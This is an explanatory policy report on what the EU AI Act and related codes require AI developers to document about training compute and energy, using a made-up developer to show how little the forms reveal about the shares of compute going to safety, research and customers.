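# What AI Transparency Laws Require Developers to Report About Compute

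## What is there to report about compute, and why ask how it is divided?

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power that large numbers of specialized chips provide for training AI models, experimenting with them and running them for customers. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used compute to decide which AI developers their rules should cover. Models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before testing the finished model. Some of the rules also require developers to record how much compute they used. How developers divide their compute among different uses, such as making models safer and making them more capable, is a separate question.

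The laws measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The main thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can do at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so one chip at full speed would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. FLOP are an amount, like liters, while chip speed is a rate in FLOP per second, like liters per minute. People often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly explains FLOPs as operations "per second".

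Inside a company the more natural units are chip-hours and dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other like this:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for the main stage of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs $187 million.

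### Where the compute goes

Training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model. The EU has had to write guidelines on which operations count. The figure describes a model rather than the company that developed it, so a company with five models has five figures.

Research compute is the compute a developer uses for work that precedes or supports the final training run of a released model, such as testing ideas on small models and then larger ones, generating artificial training data, and training entire models that the company never releases.

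Inference means running a finished model. Most people encounter it as customers, when a chatbot answers their question. Developers also run their own models internally, as agents that write code, launch experiments and read the results. The research and engineering that AI systems do inside the company is called AI labor. One can measure it in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), hours of agents' work, or the compute the agents consume. That compute counts here as research compute because the agents are doing research, even though the chips do the same kind of work when serving customers.

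Outsiders mostly have to guess how large each part is. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated how OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was divided. Press reports based on documents for investors gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending. It could not tell how OpenAI separated training from research, so it combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

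Then it estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. This window is slightly later than the spending period because models come out some time after they are trained. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied a guess at the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by a guess at the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price. The low ends of those ranges give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, so the estimate is uncertain. The central estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million, a tenth of R&D spending and about 7% of the total compute bill. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter.

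One company's figures for one year might not be typical. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute, which was $141 million and $216 million respectively over periods of about a year. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates are very uncertain, but at all three, a report on the training compute of released models would have left out more than three quarters of R&D compute spending. The gap is probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments use chips less efficiently than long training runs.

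More recent figures cover the broader split between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was roughly half R&D and half inference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the money went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

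### A made-up developer, and four things to ask it

Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 H100 chips busy for a year. It uses 10% of the chip time for the final training run of a model that it releases, 40% for serving customers and 50% for research (4% for safety and 46% for other research). Over the year, that is equivalent to 10,000 chips for the final run, 40,000 for customers, 4,000 for safety and 46,000 for other research.

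The developer is small by present standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five companies on Epoch AI's list, had an estimated 615,000 at the end of 2025. The developer's division of compute is realistic enough, since R&D takes 60% of the total, which is between OpenAI's shares for 2024 and 2025, and the final training run takes a sixth of R&D compute, which is within the range that Denain and Wu found. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed during the final run, the run uses about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over the higher threshold.

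A rule could ask this developer for four kinds of information.

| What a rule could ask for | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether a model passes a threshold | Yes, one model is above 10^26 FLOP |
| The total for one model | About 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The total for the company | 876 million chip-hours |
| The division by purpose | 10% final run, 46% other research, 4% safety research, 40% customers |

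Knowing whether a model passes a threshold is useful mainly for deciding who has to obey a law. A model's total compute lets a regulator compare it with other models, but it covers only a tenth of what this developer's chips did during the year. The company's total shows the scale of the whole operation. The public now has such a figure for Anthropic, in dollars, because American securities law requires a prospectus from a company that wants to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the prospectus figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

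Suppose the developer now shifts chips from other research to safety, raising safety's share from 4% to 20%. Nearly everyone who worries about AI risk would want to know, but only the last row of the table would change.

That row can also mislead if nobody specifies which total the percentages are based on. Safety work takes 4% of the developer's total compute, 6.7% of its R&D compute (research and the final run together) and 8% of its research compute alone, and the developer could truthfully publish whichever figure it preferred. Anthropic has estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, and if R&D took more than half of the company's compute, as it did of the bill, safety work took between 3% and 6% of the total.

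A full answer to how a company divides its compute would look something like the accounts in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). The paper proposes that each company log all its work in chip-hours, label it by type, and publish the shares. In one of the paper's two invented examples, capabilities R&D takes 66% of compute, while in the other it takes 20% and customers get 51%.

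### Why the division matters more as AI does the research

When people did nearly all the research, outsiders had some rough signs of a company's priorities. Safety researchers have job titles and publish papers, and the press notices when many of them resign. AI agents provide none of these signs, and a developer can move a thousand agents from one project to another by changing their instructions.

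The agents are already good enough at both kinds of work for this to matter. IFP, a Washington think tank that reviewed the evidence in August 2026, describes two results from Anthropic. On a task of speeding up AI training, which is capabilities work, the company's models now do much better than people given the same amount of time. On an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers, when each side had five to seven days. Anthropic's managers decide which kind of work the models do next month, and nobody outside the company can observe that decision.

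How fast research is speeding up as a result is in dispute. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as their estimate for full automation of AI research. IFP also points out that Epoch AI's benchmarks, as of August 2026, had registered no recent acceleration in what models can do. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, has since estimated that Anthropic's research did accelerate over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's part at under half, because the company was adding research chips at the same time. The argument rests on a simple model in which labor, human or AI, combines with compute:

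Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under one formula for progress in AI software generally, ten times the labor on the same chips gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. Labor alone helps less because researchers need to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. The formula's exponents are assumptions, but if safety research behaves at all similarly, a developer could assign many AI agents to it and get little from them because they had too few chips. Anyone who wanted to know how seriously a company took safety research would therefore have to ask about both AI labor and compute.

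Policy proposals have also begun to depend on how companies divide their compute. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP's version of pacing would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and, past some threshold, give companies incentives to move chips and people from that research to serving customers, new applications, or research on safety and society's resilience. A government would struggle to run such a policy if it did not know how companies were already using their chips.

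A reader would also need to see more than the safety share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and considers which of the other two should give up compute when safety research gets more. If customers do, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If capability research does, they arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also delays the benefits. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts out less worried. Nobody has measured how much each chip-hour improves safety, so those numbers are best read as illustrations. Whatever the true numbers are, a developer could double its safety share without slowing its capabilities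 work, and a reader would have to see the other shares to know.

Companies have volunteered information of this kind before. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to safety. According to one person cited by Quartz, it did not make clear whether that meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Outsiders learned from leaks how much was delivered. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the company's Superalignment team never came close to 20%, and the New Yorker's reporting, as summarized by Tech Brew, puts the share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

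Anthropic published its 6% figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with estimates of how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. AI-driven work took about 12% of R&D compute in the same July week. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. For now, the company picks the week and decides what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider that line too fuzzy to draw perfectly. Anthropic could also stop publishing the figures at any time unless a law required it to continue.

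### The laws and codes, by date

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- June 2024: the European Union enacts the AI Act, which includes duties for developers of general-purpose AI models.
- July 2025: the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.
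- September 2025: Governor Newsom of California signs the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Hochul of New York signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June.
- 2026: Congress considers federal bills on frontier AI.

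## What must developers document about compute and energy under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the European Union to keep a technical file that includes how much compute they used to train the model and how much energy it consumes. This duty applies to many models besides the largest, because the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. That threshold is a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

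Article 53(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires the "provider" of a model to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Annex XI lists the information authorities can request, and Annex XII lists the information that goes to "downstream" companies, which build products on somebody else's model.

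### What the two annexes list

Points 2(d) and 2(e) of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* cover compute and energy. Point 2(d) begins with "the computational resources used to train the model" and gives the number of floating point operations as an example. Because that is only an example, a provider could apparently use another unit, such as chip-hours. The words "the model" matter more because they limit the figure to one product. The figure therefore includes compute from earlier experiments and abandoned models only to the extent that the Commission's counting rules treat it as part of training that product.

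The annex then lists "training time" but does not define it. The term could mean calendar days or the total days of work across all chips. For a run on 40,000 chips, the second figure is 40,000 times the first.

Point 2(d) ends with "other relevant details related to the training", the loosest phrase of the three. A regulator might reasonably take it to include how much of a model's training went into making it refuse dangerous requests. The phrase would be much harder to apply to a safety team's experiments on other models, or to the chips used to serve customers, because neither has much to do with training the documented model.

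Point 2(e) requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from information about the computational resources it used, so it can comply without measuring electricity use directly.

Under the list's opening words, the file must contain "at least" the listed items, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives the makers of small models some room to write less.

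For models with systemic risk, the second section of Annex XI also requires providers to document the methods and results of their evaluations, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and any changes to the model through "alignment and fine-tuning". These requirements are the closest the annex comes to covering safety work. Providers must describe what they did, but they don't have to report how much compute or labor they used.

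The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* repeats much of this list for downstream companies, including the model's architecture, its license and the kind of data behind it. It leaves out points 2(d) and 2(e) of Annex XI, as well as the number of data points. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that training compute depends mainly on the amount of data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns). A firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model therefore gets neither the compute figure nor the data count it would need to work it out.

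### The compute fields of the Model Documentation Form

Annex XI has almost nothing on units and precision. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies that detail in its transparency chapter, which came from a working group led by Oliver and Bommasani. The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form with tick-boxes that show who may see each item. Companies that sign the code must document everything in the form, although they may lay it out differently. Companies that have not signed can comply by other adequate means, and for compute they start from the looser wording of Annex XI.

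Many fields come in two versions, a precise one for the AI Office and a rougher one for the national authorities that supervise AI in each member state. For training time, the AI Office gets the number of calendar days and the number of "hardware days" for each type of chip, both to at least one significant figure. The form's example of hardware days is 4 × 10^5 Nvidia A100 days plus 2 × 10^5 Nvidia H100 days. National authorities get one of four ranges, from less than one month to more than six. In both versions, the provider also states which period it is measuring.

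Developers give the AI Office the total amount of computation to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. They give national authorities only the order of magnitude, such as 10^24. Developers can measure or estimate the total.

A third field, visible to both kinds of authority, is for the method the provider used to calculate the total. The form needs this field because the EU has not prescribed a method. Under Article 53(5), reproduced in *Article 53 obligations for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission may set calculation methods so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. The form's method fields apply in the absence of such rules. Two companies could then calculate the total for the same training run differently, and both would comply as long as they described their methods.

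The heading "Computational resources (during training)" has no other fields. Elsewhere in the form, providers describe the stages of training in about 400 words and explain their main design choices in about 200. These descriptions could mention safety training, but the form has no separate field for the compute it used.

### The energy fields

The form has one figure for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours (MWh) to at least two significant figures, and one figure about inference that is not in units of energy. National authorities see both figures at the same precision as the AI Office. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 law firm guide, describes the energy duty as "a breakdown of the energy consumption", which makes it sound more demanding than it is.

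The developer from the earlier example released one model. Suppose its final training run occupied 40,000 of its chips for three months, or 2,190 hours, and that each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts (kW) on average, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The 1.4 kW is an assumption. The calculation is then:

Energy = chips × power per chip × hours = 40,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,190 h ≈ 123,000 MWh

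The developer would enter 1.2 × 10^5 MWh. If it counted only the chips and not the surrounding equipment, using the H100's rated maximum of 0.7 kW, the figure would be half as large. The form does not specify which figure is correct. The developer explains its method in a separate field, with a recommended length of 100 words, and the AI Office would have to read that explanation before comparing two companies' figures.

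Under the fallback in Annex XI, the developer could also start from its compute total:

Energy = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × power per chip

With 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP and chips that reach 40% of their peak speed, this again gives about 123,000 MWh. If the developer assumed 30% instead, it would get about 164,000 MWh for the same run. A regulator could check the compute total against a metered electricity figure, but not against an energy figure calculated from that total, because the calculation adds assumptions and no independent evidence.

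Providers may write "N/A" if they cannot estimate the energy because a cloud company or chip supplier has not given them critical information, but they must then say what is missing. This could happen often because many developers rent their chips, but a developer that knows its compute and its type of chip can nearly always make some estimate.

Oliver and Bommasani limited the inference field to the computation a model needs for a benchmark task. They explain in a footnote that a model's energy consumption includes inference, but that the energy for inference depends on more than the model itself. The provider picks the task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, names the hardware and enters the number of operations.

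Like a car's official fuel consumption, the result is a rate and doesn't show total use. If the developer's model needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, the entry for 100,000 tokens is 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP. The entry would be the same if the model had ten users or a hundred million, or if the developer ran thousands of copies as research agents day and night. Calculating total compute from the benchmark would require the number of tokens the model generated, and there is no field for that number.

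These rules can let national authorities estimate training compute more precisely than the compute fields alone seem to allow. An entry of 10^26 FLOP is vague, but an authority that also knew that training used 1.2 × 10^5 MWh could divide that by 1.4 kW per chip to get about 86 million chip-hours. At 30% to 40% utilization, that comes to between 0.9 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The authority would have to know or guess the type of chip, but the provider may well name it when describing its method.

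### Who sees the file

Providers give the AI Office the form only on request. Under the code, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and it may ask only for the items it strictly needs for its tasks at that time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk product that one company built on another company's model. Providers send the documents over EU SEND, a secure platform, and officials must keep trade secrets and other business information confidential.

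Downstream companies receive their part of the form automatically. That part omits the fields on training compute, energy and inference, and it gives the number of parameters as one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion. The provider normally has 14 days to answer requests for more information. Companies can make these requests if they need the information to understand what the model can and cannot do or to meet their own legal duties, which would rarely be true of a compute total.

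Signatories publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream companies can use to send requests. They are "encouraged to consider" whether they can also publish some or all of the other information they document. The Act does require providers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but that summary covers data, not compute or energy.

When a provider updates the file, it must keep the older versions until ten years after the model went on the market. If the AI Office investigated a company in 2034, it could look up what the company had recorded in 2026. It may also turn out that nobody outside the company ever reads the file.

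### Which models need a file, and from when

The documentation duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Under the code, a provider must have the documentation ready when it puts a model on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a provider's duties begin with pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from bulk data) and continue through every later change. In practice, a company has to keep records while it trains a model and complete them by the release date, so a model it drops before release has no deadline for completing them.

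Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep this documentation if their license and release meet the Act's conditions. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that meets the conditions can therefore omit the documentation for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but generally needs it for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. White & Case expected this to tempt companies to launch before the cutoff. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever its name. The later deadline may therefore also apply to a product released in late 2026, if it descends from a model that was on the market in July 2025. The Commission acknowledges this in its FAQ and adds that telling whether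 a release is a new model may require non-public technical details, so outsiders often cannot know whether a company already needs documentation for its latest product.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the documentation duty for general-purpose models, either annex, or the August 2027 date. The "Article 53" it amends is in a regulation on civil aviation, not in the AI Act.

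Some of the changes relate indirectly to compute and energy documentation. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, and it must publish its assessment of whether each code is adequate. The recitals, which precede the articles and explain them, say that codes have "limited legal effect" and give companies no presumption of conformity. The AI Office also gained wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own models. The Commission kept its power to standardize how providers calculate compute and energy.

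### Models that stay inside the company

These documentation requirements depend on a company "placing a model on the market", and a company might only use a research agent internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such models.

The argument that the Act does not cover general-purpose models used only inside a company relies on the Act's wording. An AI system is a model together with the interface and tools that make it usable, and the Act applies once a provider puts a system "into service", which can include the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of these models also excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. Recital 97 adds that the duties do not apply when a company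 uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A research agent fits this description, because a model cannot run experiments without access to code, chips and other tools. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than reading "market" so broadly that it includes the provider's own business. That reading would remove most of the difference between the two legal phrases. If internal general-purpose models were left out, the Act could also, oddly, apply to in-house systems that use weaker, specialized models and exempt those that use the strongest ones.

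The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer document, treats a company's internal use of a model as market placement in at least two cases: when the model is essential to something the company offers to others in the Union, and when the use affects the rights of people there. A company whose agents do much of the engineering for its next commercial model would find it hard to call them inessential, but the document does not discuss that case. It also says that the exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. This may be the most important statement on the subject, because those are the models that frontier companies would want as research agents. However, the document is interpreting a recital, and neither is binding in the way an article is.

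A model used only by staff in California could still fall outside the Act, because it is not obviously on the EU market or in service in the EU. On Pistillo's reading, the Act could cover a foreign company's internal system if employees in the EU use it or its output.

The Act separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but it does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By that standard, a model that a company uses to make its next product more capable would not be exempt. Pistillo suggests that the exemption might cover "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior,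 and models trained for research into how neural networks work internally.

Both examples are safety research. If Pistillo is right, the exemption would cover some safety research, but developers would still have to document an agent that works on capabilities. An estimate of a company's safety share based on this documentation would then leave out part of the safety work.

If the duty to document begins only at release, a model can do months of research before its developer has to complete the file. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites a 2026 estimate by METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average.

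Even the broadest reading of the Act would add little information about AI labor. The company would complete one more form for the internal model, with a training total and an inference benchmark. The form would still not include the compute the model used while doing research.

### The made-up developer's form

The developer's model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must keep a documentation file even if it releases the model as open source. If only the final run counts as training, the entries in the file would look like this.

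| Field | AI Office's version | National authorities' version |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (calendar) | 9 × 10^1 days | 1–3 months |
| Training time (hardware) | 4 × 10^6 H100 days | Not included |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Training energy | 1.2 × 10^5 MWh | 1.2 × 10^5 MWh |
| Inference benchmark (100,000 tokens) | 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP |

The AI Office could check these numbers against each other. At full speed, 4 million H100 days would yield about 3.4 × 10^26 operations, so the training total implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak. The true figure is 40%, and the difference comes from rounding. A result of 5% or 90% would have given the AI Office good reason to suspect a mistake or a false entry.

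The form accounts for 88 million of the 876 million chip-hours the developer used during the year. It has no entry for compute that went to customers, safety research or other research. Every number in the table would stay the same if the developer moved chips from other research to safety, as in the earlier example, or if it closed its safety team.

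## What counts as training compute under the EU rules?

The made-up developer filled in its form assuming that only the final training run counts. The EU's counting rules also include some of the work around that run, such as generating private training data, but exclude most experiments. Besides going in the documentation file, the total helps determine which models are presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

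### The 10^25 threshold and the duty to notify

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to such models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The made-up developer's final run used more than twelve times that amount.

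Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. Most companies will know before training ends. Recital 112 says that training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training. A company whose estimate is below 10^25 has to keep tracking the total throughout development, since later training can push it past the threshold.

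In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider six moments that could count as the point when a company "knows", from planning the infrastructure up to a year ahead to finishing the run. They favor the moment when the company commits its chips, a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then it has tested the design on smaller models and has a good estimate of the compute, but has not yet used most of it.

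The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the chips assigned to each phase of training, the expected utilization and a timetable, so that officials could check the estimate.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class, because it considers that the risks still need continuous management. A provider that fails to notify the Commission may face a fine.

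France and Germany pushed to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, so that officials can concentrate on the most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests how hard it is to plan staffing around a fixed threshold. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

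The AI Office has begun enforcement. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What goes into the total

Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular compute that directly updates its parameters. For models without systemic risk, providers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters.

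| Activity | Does it count toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, because they update the parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No, if they are purely diagnostic |
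| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No, if they help only through what people learn from them |
| Training a "parent" model that then teaches this one | No |
| Training reward models and other helpers | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

The entry for reinforcement learning needs interpretation because the annex does not name the technique. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The compute used for these adjustments plainly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, because generating them contributes to the model's capabilities and closely resembles generating private synthetic data. For such data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

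Leaving out the compute used to generate a model's attempts during training could exclude nearly all of its training compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP, so more than 99% of the compute went into playing.

They disagree with the Commission about ordinary synthetic data, however, and would exclude the compute used to generate it if the developer could reuse the data for other models. Otherwise, a company that generates its data would report more compute than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that this proposal fits poorly with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

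Excluding parent models leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a more capable one. Suppose a company trains a parent with 10^26 FLOP, never releases it, and uses it to teach a model whose own training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The released model stays under the threshold even though much of its ability comes from the larger run. The Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities, but would have to notice it first. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give a real example of the same omission in dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of the stronger model that helped teach it.

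Another exclusion may not apply when AI agents do the research. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. If an AI agent runs the experiments, interprets them and rewrites the training code, the lessons are no longer learned only by humans. On a literal reading, the exclusion would not apply, and the general rule might bring that research compute into the total. The Commission probably did not intend this and does not discuss it in the annex, but it says the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

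For now, most of the made-up developer's research doesn't count toward the reported total. Suppose that 3 of the 46 percentage points of chip time it spends on other research went to generating private training data, with the chips working as efficiently as in the final run. Generating the data adds about 0.37 × 10^26 FLOP to the final run's 1.25 × 10^26, so the developer reports 1.6 × 10^26. The reported total then covers 13% of the year's chip time instead of 10%.

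### When a company modifies somebody else's model

Companies often fine-tune models that others have built, and the European Commission did not want to treat every such company as the provider of a new model. Under its guideline, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high bar that most fine-tuning will not reach.

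The made-up developer's model used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and a third of that is about 5 × 10^25. But the developer doesn't have to tell downstream companies its compute total. A company that doesn't know the total and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the figure that would apply if the company knew the total.

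A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and meet the other systemic-risk duties. The Commission justifies the fixed fraction on the grounds that larger models need more compute for the same modification. But compute is a weak guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Casper and colleagues note that modest amounts of further training can substantially alter a highly capable model.

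### Two ways to calculate the total

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilization. A run on 40,000 chips for three months (7.9 million seconds), with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilization, gives:

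C = 40,000 × 7.9 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

The architecture method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. If the run trained a model with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion tokens, the result is the same:

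C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 2.1 × 10^13 = 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

The two methods match exactly here because the example uses convenient numbers. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 estimates for real models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would therefore require providers to report both results and use an average, whereas the Commission's guidelines let providers choose one method.

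The architecture formula is written for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for these P should include only the active ones. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the true total would be 1.26 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The formula also leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but these usually add little to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

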